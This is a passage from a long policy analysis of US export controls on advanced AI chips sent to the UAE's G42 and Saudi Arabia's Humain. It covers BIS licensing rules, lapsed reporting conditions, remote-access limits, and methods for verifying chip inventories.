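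The last of these covers the case where a customer trains a model in one country and moves the weights to another. A chip inventory would not detect this because the chips do not move.

The rule is stricter about the hardware than about the customers. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than described. No outside body has to test the customer checks, although BIS promised to routinely confirm relevant parts of the seller's certification by methods of its choice. Applicants submit a list of remote users, but the rule sets no timetable for updating it, and a cloud company's customers may change every week. BIS could require updates in an individual licence. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did so for G42, and they know less about the terms for a data centre in Abu Dhabi than about the published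 terms for one in Shanghai.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, general US export rules did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Any duty G42 had to turn away remote customers must therefore have come mainly from its licences and contracts.

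BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November by requiring a licence for chips that the seller knows will remotely supply significant compute to Chinese companies. The requirement applies worldwide and extends to customers whose ultimate parent is in Macau or any D:5 country. It also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

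The new rule lets G42 serve Chinese companies without a licence below a threshold that BIS set at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The January rule covered chips of up to 21,000 TPP each, and about 570 chips at that level would reach the threshold. GB300s are faster, so fewer of them would reach it, well under 2% of the 35,000 that the United States approved for G42 in 2025.

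The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Suppose the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese group rents 300 of the 21,000-TPP chips at each of two sites. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, which is within the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and a licence is necessary. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This may be sensible compliance, but an operator could also use separate sites to stay under the limit. To tell the difference, an official would need to know how the sites are connected as well as how many chips each holds.

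Gulf operators still have licensing duties after chips are delivered. If a data centre that had no large Chinese customers later takes one on, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. BIS did not list the UAE or Saudi Arabia among the countries with a high risk of diversion, but its remote access control applies to data centres "wherever located". Under that wording, the control covers Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42, even though G42 has not needed licences for ordinary purchases since July. Both companies have to know who owns their customers and how much compute each customer uses.

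The rule does not necessarily require operators to report that information to officials. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US-headquartered companies must file monthly reports if they want to receive chips without a licence in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's outline of the rule includes no such requirement for the Gulf. An Emirati operator with no Chinese customers above the threshold may therefore complete all the checks without reporting the results to anyone.

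Host governments have something at stake too. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The UAE gained a higher status only in July and could lose it because of a customer in a data centre on its territory. The Emirati government therefore has its own reason to find out who rents the chips, and a monitoring system that only American officials can see would not help it much.

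### What "voluntary" means for the assurance

Helberg testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026, the day after G42 announced its framework. He called the framework a pilot for a possible model "on a voluntary basis", using cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. According to Combs, he also told the committee that the COP could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly accessing the clusters G42 owns and uses in the UAE.

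These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the COP is truly voluntary, G42 could pause it, leave out a cluster or stop recording certain customers without breaking any rule. It would be most tempted to do so when the records were embarrassing, which is also when US officials would most need them. Officials could still request records under their ordinary export-control powers, but they would lose the continuous monitoring that the system was meant to provide.

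G42 may have little choice but to cooperate. The State Department's account of the March meeting linked continued access to American chips with "demonstrable security compliance", and a company that wants each new generation of Nvidia hardware has good reason to comply. A voluntary scheme might collect more information, and sooner, than a regulator could easily demand. But this pressure works better on future purchases than on chips already running, and it depends on US officials being willing to hold up a sale. Neither government has published what would count as a failure.

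G42's licences may have made parts of the COP compulsory, and Helberg may have been referring only to how the project began. But an official has said the scheme is voluntary, and no public document makes it binding. A voluntary arrangement between G42 and Washington also gives an Emirati ministry no right to the data and places no duty on the American companies that run their own chips in the UAE.

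US law may yet make some of these checks compulsory. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, lawmakers were pushing to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in 2025 to require location verification on exported AI chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably focus more on end-use checks in the Gulf. If the law required location checks to be built in, they would no longer depend on G42's goodwill, but records of who rents the chips, and for what, would still mostly depend on it.

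## The July 2026 rule that let named UAE recipients buy without licences

On 10 July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 and a short list of other recipients in the UAE, and four days later it published the rule in the Federal Register. Dropping the requirement also removed the usual means of attaching reporting duties to these recipients' chips, and the rule puts no new duty on G42 to report its chips. G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027.

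### Why most buyers in the UAE still need a licence

The EAR sort countries into groups that determine which restrictions and exceptions apply. BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3, for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, for missile technology, and into A:5, the most favoured group. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes the placement as odd because the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes. The law firm explains that BIS trusts most A:5 countries as a whole but vets individual recipients in the UAE.

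The UAE's move from country group D:4 to A:5 would by itself have let almost every buyer there get the most powerful chips without a licence. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced its country-based licence requirement for these chips only in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and it exempted any country that was also in A:5 or A:6. BIS therefore announced in the Federal Register that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE, except for the recipients on its new list.

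BIS named the UAE in the regulation for the less powerful class of controlled chips and added the exemption for listed recipients. It did not change the requirement for the most powerful class. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS is relying for the most powerful class on the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which is still in the regulations. The administration has disowned that rule. If BIS deleted it and restored the earlier wording, the requirement for the most powerful chips would no longer cover the UAE unless BIS named the country there too.

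The exemption for the most powerful chips appears in the list and in BIS's introduction to the rule, but not in the provision that imposes the licence requirement. Covington infers that BIS intends the same exemption to apply to both classes, which is almost certainly right, since the list refers to both.

### Who is on the list

The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. A shipment of chips qualifies only if the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that receives it in the end) and every end user are listed. Some recipients may also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military and dual-use goods under certain conditions.

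| Approved recipients | Related bodies | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Names one G42 subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes subsidiaries | Yes | None |

Suppose G42 wants to sell servers to an Emirati bank. The bank is not on the list, so the sale needs a licence. G42 could transfer the same servers to Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary without a licence, and BIS would receive no application recording the transfer. The bank could instead rent the servers over a network, and it would presumably not count as an end user because it would never receive the hardware.

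The list does not tie chips to a site either. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, and a note allows deliveries to any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to STA, for which neither company is eligible, so BIS probably drafted it in a hurry. A licence gives somewhat more information because it can name approved users by location, but under BIS's § 750.7, the recipient can change its address within the country without anyone notifying BIS. Knowing which building holds the chips has always depended on extra licence conditions.

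Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The Secretary also decides whether the approval covers chips, STA or both. BIS promised to weigh the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record for STA, but not for chips. It did not make approval depend on keeping or sharing an inventory.

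MGX, the state-backed investment firm, still needs licences. BIS says it intends to review MGX's applications favourably, but only in one sentence of the rule's introduction, not in the regulations themselves. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule, and describes the firm's use of a Trump-linked cryptocurrency. MGX's chips could end up better documented than G42's, because BIS can write a reporting condition into every licence it grants for them.

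The end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR still apply to recipients on the list. Chips for a company with a Chinese parent still need a licence. Covington explains that a licence is also needed if the seller knows the chips will train AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties and the models are meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These rules require sellers and operators to check their customers, but none requires a regular count of chips.

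### What happens to the reporting duties

Reporting duties in a licence apply only to chips shipped under it, so they do not cover G42's new purchases. Chips that arrived earlier fall under § 750.7(i), a general BIS provision. Under that provision, once goods can be exported without a licence, conditions that applied only because of the licence no longer bind the exporter or the foreign recipient. The exporter remains liable for earlier violations, and the goods remain subject to the EAR. The July rule amended three parts of the regulations but not the part that contains this provision.

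On a plain reading, any reporting conditions on chips that G42 had already received ended on 10 July. Microsoft is also on the list, so its conditions would have lapsed for all the chips it had received and was using itself.

Neither Covington nor Squire Patton Boggs discusses § 750.7(i), and BIS has not published the licences or explained how it applies the provision to them. The licence conditions would still apply to chips whose end user is not listed. G42 may also owe reports under another document, such as the May 2025 agreement between the two governments or its contract with Microsoft. That duty would continue even if the licence conditions ended, but outsiders cannot check whether it exists.

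Sellers have a reason to use a licence exception where they can, since it saves time and paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to assess promptly whether licensed shipments or pending applications qualify for one. This is ordinary legal advice, but BIS can no longer set individual terms for shipments that move out of the licensing system.

Exporters must still keep records and make export filings for shipments under licences and the STA exception, but BIS did not specify what applies to chips that need neither a licence nor an exception, such as those G42 now receives. The general record-keeping rules probably cover these sales too, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises companies to continue full reviews of records, end uses and sanctions.

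The export filings have a larger gap because the Automated Export System records only goods leaving the United States. It would miss a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. The seller and the shipping company would have records of that shipment, but BIS could request them only if it knew which companies to ask.

The rule also removed a reason to keep a running total of shipments. A licence authorises a fixed quantity and value of goods, so someone has to check shipments against the limit. G42 can now buy "without a publicly stated quantity limit", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The rule sets no limit, though the two governments may have agreed on one privately.

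Suppose that G42 received 10,000 chips under licence before July and buys 20,000 more without one. It then passes 3,000 to Microsoft and scraps 200:

10,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 − 200 = 26,800

An American official who obtained every seller's records would count 30,000 chips delivered to G42. The official would learn about the other 3,200 only by asking G42 or Microsoft, or by visiting the data centre. No public rule requires either company to report those changes. G42 may be reporting them through its common operating picture, but an official has described that scheme as voluntary.

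BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours and $950 in paperwork. These estimates cover all goods affected by the rule, not just chips. They do not indicate how much information BIS gave up, because one application can cover thousands of chips, and the licence's conditions could require reports for as long as the chips are in use.

### BIS's reasons and the Iran war

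In a press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS said the UAE received its new status because it is a Major Defense Partner of the United States and supports US security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the 2026 American military campaign against Iran. BIS also said the UAE was committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of US technology and had reaffirmed its promise, under the May 2025 agreement, to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

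The Iran war seems to have strongly influenced the rule. Two weeks before the rule, DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) reported that the war had put pressure on Abu Dhabi's plans to become an AI hub. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, approached the White House directly after the war began. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* argues that US officials probably wanted to reward a vocal supporter in the war and get AI investment between the two countries back on track.

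In its statement on the rule, G42 gave its own side more of the credit, saying the decision reflected years of engagement and the "significant work" of the UAE and industry on technology protection. The company promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards" but did not specifically commit to reporting chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also defended the change on security grounds in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

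BIS cited the UAE's system of trade controls and the work of a BIS officer with the local authorities. But the Federal Register notice does not mention G42's security framework or the common operating picture, and it reports no results from the conditions set in November 2025. The approval is therefore weak evidence that G42 had passed a test of how it accounts for its chips.

US officials may have had other reasons for confidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal account of Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. Gannon reportedly examined the company's leadership, partners and security practices, and Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington expected. If the account is right, some of the trust in G42 came from intelligence work. That trust could survive the end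 of licensing, but a registrar in either country could not use it to count chips.

### G42's talks about American ownership

BIS explained in its introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 must reapply to stay on the list unless they become US companies by 6 April 2027. The note attached to the list has no exception for becoming a US company, and both approvals end automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Covington treats a change to US status as enough to prevent the expiry. BIS probably intends that too, but as the note is worded, G42 would still need BIS to act.

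As Squire Patton Boggs points out, the rule does not define "US companies". The definition could depend on where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of it. For Chinese companies, BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If it applied the same test to G42, opening an office in Delaware would do little to make G42 a US company, while a sale to an American parent might be enough.

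By 15 July the Wall Street Journal had reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On 4 September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. G42 already had American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they did not control it. No deal was public by early December.

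American ownership would give G42 a permission with no expiry date, as the eight American companies already have. That permission would still depend on a list that BIS can amend, so The Next Web goes too far when it argues that American ownership is attractive because it "converts a licence into a property right".

A sale could make G42's records easier for the US government to obtain, because an American parent would be directly subject to US law. It might also weaken any informal access the Emirati leadership has through its ties to the company. The UAE could still pass a law requiring the new owner to report its chips, since the data centres would remain on Emirati territory.

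### How long the permissions can last

The United States can revise the whole arrangement quickly because it is administrative, as Squire Patton Boggs stresses. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment, and this one took effect four days before publication. BIS could shorten the list or add a reporting duty in the same way.

Licences are hardly more secure, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any of them without notice under § 750.8. They usually run for four years, however, while the rule gave G42 only 270 days. Either period would be short for a company planning a 5-gigawatt campus.

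The expiry date gives Washington some leverage until April, because G42 may need BIS's approval again and so has good reason to keep sharing information, whether or not it must. If Commerce takes the full 35 days to decide and reply, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March. The leverage would weaken if G42 joined the American companies that have no expiry date, though BIS could still threaten to remove G42.

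If the approval lapses, new shipments to G42 will need licences, and BIS can attach reporting conditions to them. The old conditions might not come back, because section 750.7(i) provides for ending conditions when a licence is no longer necessary but not for reviving them when the requirement returns. G42 would then have to report some of its chips, but not those bought or released from conditions during the previous nine months. The last reported closing stock would no longer match what was in the data centres, so someone would have to count the chips again before the old accounts could resume.

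## What the United States required of Humain and Saudi Arabia

Humain received its approval on the same day as G42 and on the same published terms, but it still needs licences because BIS left Saudi Arabia out of the July 2026 rule. Any reporting duties in those licences are therefore probably still in force, while G42's have probably lapsed.

### Humain and its owner

Humain builds data centres, rents out compute and sells its own AI products. According to Arab News, these include the Arabic language model Allam, a chatbot and a line of computers. The company belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund but is also raising money elsewhere. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported its latest financing agreements in November 2026.

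Humain was six months old when the United States approved chip exports to it. By then, G42 had spent a year and a half under its assurance agreement with Microsoft, so US officials had some record by which to judge G42. Microsoft also partners with Humain, but the two companies have not announced a similar agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in November 2025

On 18 November 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, the White House announced a memorandum of understanding on AI. The next day the Saudi foreign minister and the US secretary of state signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). These could be two documents or two names for the same one.

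The US commitments are clearer than the Saudi ones. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), the memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American AI systems. The State Department's summary, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), begins with the supply of advanced semiconductors.

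In return, Saudi Arabia apparently has to keep the technology safe. The White House wrote that the memorandum protects the technology "from foreign influence" but did not explain how. Citing unnamed sources, Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the US agreements with both Gulf countries include terms to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries.

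The rest is joint work on AI applications, infrastructure, skills and investment. The Saudi communications ministry also expects joint research and knowledge transfer to the kingdom (Gad, 2025, *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*).

None of these summaries includes a number of chips, a delivery date or a duty to keep records. When the reporter Kelley asked for more, the White House replied that it had no further details. The UAE's ambassador, by contrast, had promised audits and oversight by both governments under his country's agreement. Memoranda of understanding are usually not legally binding, so Humain's enforceable duties most likely come from its licences.

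### The approval and Humain's plans

The Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain, a small part of what the company has announced.

| Announced | Plan | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Data centres with Nvidia chips | Up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Nvidia purchases for Saudi Arabia and the United States | Up to 600,000 chips or other infrastructure products over three years |
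| November 2025 | Data centre with xAI, using Nvidia chips | 500 megawatts |
| November 2025 | Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | 100 megawatts at first, up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 |
| November 2025 | "Halo" cluster with Luma AI, a US video-generation company | 2 gigawatts |
| October 2026 | Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips |

The plans may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. According to EconoTimes, Humain did not say whether the October expansion counts towards its earlier targets. The 600,000 figure also includes chips for data centres in the United States, which need no export licence. Even if only a tenth of the 600,000 chips went to Saudi Arabia, Humain would need permission for 25,000 more than the United States has approved.

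At Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the 500-megawatt xAI site would hold 250,000 chips. Humain's plans for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, allow more power per chip. They allot 70 megawatts to about 21,000 chips, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At that rate the xAI site would hold 150,000 chips, still more than four times the approved number.

The October expansion might also exceed the limit, although 27,000 is less than 35,000. Its first phase has about 6,000 chips of the current Blackwell generation. If each of these counts as one GB300, and Humain has used none of its allowance, this much is left for the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips:

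(35,000 − 6,000) ÷ 21,000 ≈ 1.4 GB300 equivalents per chip

Vera Rubin is a newer and faster generation, so its conversion rate may well be higher. The 18,000 GB300s from the May 2025 plan would use more than half the allowance if Humain bought them as well. But the American customer due to get 50 of the 84 megawatts might bring in its chips under its own licence. Commerce has not published its conversion rates or explained whose licence would cover a tenant's chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether Humain needs another approval.

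### Licences and deliveries since November 2025

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips, as quoted in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The Commerce Department was more cautious, announcing that BIS was still "engaging" with both companies on the requirements. Amin may have meant that Humain could buy the full 35,000 chips, or that it had no more paperwork to complete.

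The best public evidence of a delivery is an August 2026 TradeArabia report that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia. The companies' announcement does not make clear how many there were or which licence covered them. Commerce set Humain's limit of 35,000 in "equivalent" chips, so AMD's products may count towards it. Alternatively, AMD may have its own approval.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a first delivery of Nvidia chips to Humain, although the UAE's ambassador confirmed one to the Emirates. Humain planned to begin installing the first phase of the October expansion before the end of 2026. It was aiming to have the American customer's Vera Rubin systems ready in June 2027 and its own a month or two later, subject to final agreements. No second approval for the company was public by early December.

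### The conditions that are public

The only conditions the Commerce Department has stated for Humain are the "security and reporting requirements" it also set for G42. Hawkins's sources declined to describe the security terms for either company. The details of these requirements are not public for either company, and neither is whether a Saudi authority sees Humain's reports.

The most specific promise is Humain's pledge not to buy equipment from Huawei. "I will never do that," Amin said in an interview three weeks before the approval, describing the pledge as one of the "detailed guarantees" the company had given US officials (The Japan Times, 2025). The published account does not list the other guarantees, and the Commerce Department has not confirmed that the Huawei pledge became a licence condition.

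If the United States required Humain to avoid Huawei equipment, compliance would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for the equipment in the server rooms. But Amin pledged only that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment in the future, which does not cover other Saudi companies or any Huawei equipment that Humain might rent. Hawkins reports that G42 went further by promising US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies.

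The United States has not published any limits on Humain's customers beyond its general export rules on Chinese-owned companies. A licence could name forbidden customers or cap the share of the chips that foreigners may use, but nobody has disclosed such a term.

Humain's products could make customer limits harder to apply. In August 2026, Humain and AMD launched a ready-made computing system for businesses in oil and gas, finance and manufacturing (Arab News, *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access*, 2026). If Humain delivers these systems to customers' own buildings, each sale gives the chips a new end user and location. The sale also needs US permission if the chips are powerful enough to require a licence. Reports that covered only Humain's data centres would miss systems installed elsewhere.

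### American tenants and operators

US companies have a large part in the Saudi plans, which include xAI's site and the AMD and Cisco venture. The venture has a first customer for its 100-megawatt data centre, which The American Bazaar links to Luma AI. The unnamed American customer would take about 60% of the power in the October expansion. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud project in the kingdom was also due to launch in 2026.

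Having American tenants may reassure Washington, since US courts and regulators can reach them more easily than Saudi ones. But there is no public sign that the United States required this, and Humain may simply be selling to the customers with the most demand. The reported plan for the UAE reserved 20% of the chips for G42, but no such split is public for Saudi Arabia.

How the chips are reported also depends on who owns them. If xAI buys them and Humain only provides the building, then the licence and any reporting duties would probably cover them separately from Humain's own chips. If Humain owns them and rents them to xAI, they would appear in Humain's accounts with xAI as the customer. Without knowing which arrangement applied, an official adding up the two companies' reports might count the same chips twice or not at all.

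### Saudi Arabia's place in the export rules

Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4, the missile-technology group that the UAE left in July. BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that it still enforces its chip licence requirement for that group, so Humain needs licences because of a listing unrelated to AI.

Saudi Arabia has received nothing comparable to the relaxation of US export rules that the UAE received in July. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) describes the UAE as the first Arab country to enter the favoured group A:5. In late August, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) listed only recipients in the UAE. In November, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) also described the July relaxation as one for the UAE, and no change for Saudi Arabia was public by early December.

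Microsoft needs a licence to bring GB300s into Riyadh but not into Abu Dhabi. A Saudi ministry also needs a licence to receive them, while the Emirati armed forces do not.

If BIS wrote reporting duties into Humain's licences, the company must keep reporting. But BIS could end this without deciding anything about chips. If it removed Saudi Arabia from D:4 without writing a special rule like the one it wrote for the UAE, it would stop enforcing the licence requirement for most Saudi buyers.

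### No known counterpart to G42's monitoring system

Amin did not mention a security framework in his message about the November 2025 approval, whereas G42 promoted one in its own announcement. Humain has not publicly named a monitoring system of either kind, and US officials have not described one.

The lack of a public design is weak evidence about what Humain does. Amin's private guarantees may have included detailed monitoring, and a company with one owner and new data centres could build a good inventory without naming it. G42 also had more reason to advertise, because it had to overcome its past ties to China. But a Saudi official who wanted to build on Humain's system would have no public design to start from.

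### The two countries compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Exemption in the EAR for listed recipients; licences for other buyers | Licences |
| Named recipients | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | Humain, in a Commerce Department announcement; no list in the EAR |
| Monitoring | G42's security framework and a pilot of its common operating picture; old licence conditions have probably lapsed | Unpublished reporting requirements, probably still in force; no named system |
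| Expiry | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; none for the others | Not disclosed; BIS licences usually run for four years |
| Publicity | Exemption and list published; monitoring known from company and official statements | Only the ceiling and one sentence on conditions published |

The United States has more public rules for the UAE, but it probably has a firmer legal right to reports from Humain than from G42. G42 may still be sharing more information in practice, since it has a system for doing so and needs BIS's goodwill before April. A dependable account requires both a described method, which G42's arrangement has, and a legal duty to report, which Humain's probably has.

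Humain's planned share listing could make the US conditions on its chips more public. A prospectus would normally describe what could stop the company from receiving chips, because investors would want to know. However, Humain has not set a date for the listing, and a prospectus might mention the conditions without giving the details a registrar would need.

Negotiating with each company separately lets BIS ask more of a company with a troubled history and improve the terms as it learns. Humain plans to acquire several hundred thousand chips, so it will have to apply for permission many times, and BIS can demand better records each time.

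The results are hard to combine. Suppose G42 reports serial numbers continuously, while Humain reports a total in GB300 equivalents twice a year. With US permission, G42 sends 1,000 chips to Humain in February. The chips leave G42's record at once but do not enter Humain's until July, so neither record includes them for five months. Even in July, they appear only as part of a total that cannot be matched to serial numbers. The validated end-user rules of 2024 would have avoided much of this, because they required every approved operator to report the same things in the same months.

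The terms can also diverge for reasons unrelated to record-keeping. When BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 but not for Humain, it published no comparison of how well the two had accounted for their chips.

Saudi Arabia has good reason to ask for the same treatment. If BIS agreed and modeled its rule on the UAE's, Humain's reporting conditions would probably lapse just as the company became free to buy many more chips.

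## Three views on whether US conditions can replace a national registry

The US conditions could make a Gulf chip registry unnecessary, make one less likely, or provide a starting point for one. US officials come closest to arguing that a registry is unnecessary, although they are really defending their own ability to keep chips away from China. Researchers who design AI treaties have published plans in which export records are expanded into a registry. No one is known to have argued that the conditions make a registry less likely, so that argument has to be reconstructed from how governments and companies behave.

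### Replacement: Washington already keeps the count

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the exporting state can find out what they sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. It cites Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. BIS also has licence applications and export filings, which a Gulf regulator starting today would lack.

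However, sales records show what a buyer has received, which may differ from what it holds now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, make this point about BIS's files and add that its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Resale widens the gap, because Nvidia's chips also reach customers through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. A defender of the US system could reply that BIS required inventory logs and half-yearly reports from validated data centres, and could write the same duty into Humain's next licence, if it has not already done so. For G42, which no longer needs licences, BIS would have to amend its rules or get the company to agree.

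David Sacks, who led the negotiations for the 2025 Gulf deals as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that checking the chips on site is easy. He wrote that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks", in a statement reproduced by the technology and China newsletter ChinaTalk. *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* (Combs, 2025) reports that Sacks made the same case at a conference that July, comparing the servers to mainframe computers. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said a month later that nobody was going to put such racks on a forklift.

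Sacks is right that the racks would be easy to count. Nvidia usually mounts 72 GB300s in a rack, so G42's 35,000 would fill about 490 racks, which two people could count in a morning. But the count would not show what was inside the racks. ChinaTalk objects that an operator could replace the chips with dummies, and that counting racks does not address remote access.

US prosecutors have since made a similar allegation. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China and set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, the equipment's weight was not much of an obstacle.

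Inspectors can guard against this by testing chips as well as counting them. They would pick serial numbers at random from a full list and have each chip prove its identity with its secret key while running. The chance of finding at least one fake is roughly:

1 − (1 − share of fakes)^(number of chips tested)

If 350 of the 35,000 chips were fakes, or 1%, a test of 300 chips would find at least one about 95% of the time. If only 35 were fakes, the same confidence would require nearly 3,000 tests. So a check for large-scale diversion can take only a few hundred tests if the list is complete and the inspector chooses the sample. An Emirati or Saudi inspector could do this as easily as an American one, so the ease of the check is no reason to leave it to Washington.

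Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that needs no visit to the data centre. BIS would name a few serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one American fleet. At that rate G42 would replace about 160 of its 35,000 chips a year. Recalling another 300 would nearly triple the number it had to remove that year. That is a larger burden than they imply, though it would still affect less than 1% of the fleet.

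The United States can also punish a false report more severely than a Gulf ministry can. If a Saudi regulator fined Humain, one part of the state would mostly be paying another, whereas BIS could refuse the company its next generation of chips. Just Security argues that Washington gave up much of this leverage in the UAE in July, leaving itself with less visibility and less legal authority. BIS can still remove a company from the approved list, and G42 will have to apply again to stay on it unless it becomes a US company by 6 April 2027. But cutting off a strategic partner would be a drastic response to a discrepancy of, say, 200 chips. A regulator that could fine a company or suspend one data centre could respond more proportionately.

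Supporters of the deals also trust American expertise. Sacks cited "extensive security requirements" (Fox Business, *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) acknowledge real concerns about the agreements but "none that the US can't address". Jacob Helberg of the State Department went further, promising "total transparency" from G42's monitoring system.

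The technical part of this argument is fairly strong. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, and the software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to time the replies. A Gulf regulator acting alone would struggle to get this from Nvidia.

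Satellite imagery can also reveal large undeclared data centres, though not the serial numbers of the chips inside them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, as one of its two case studies. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

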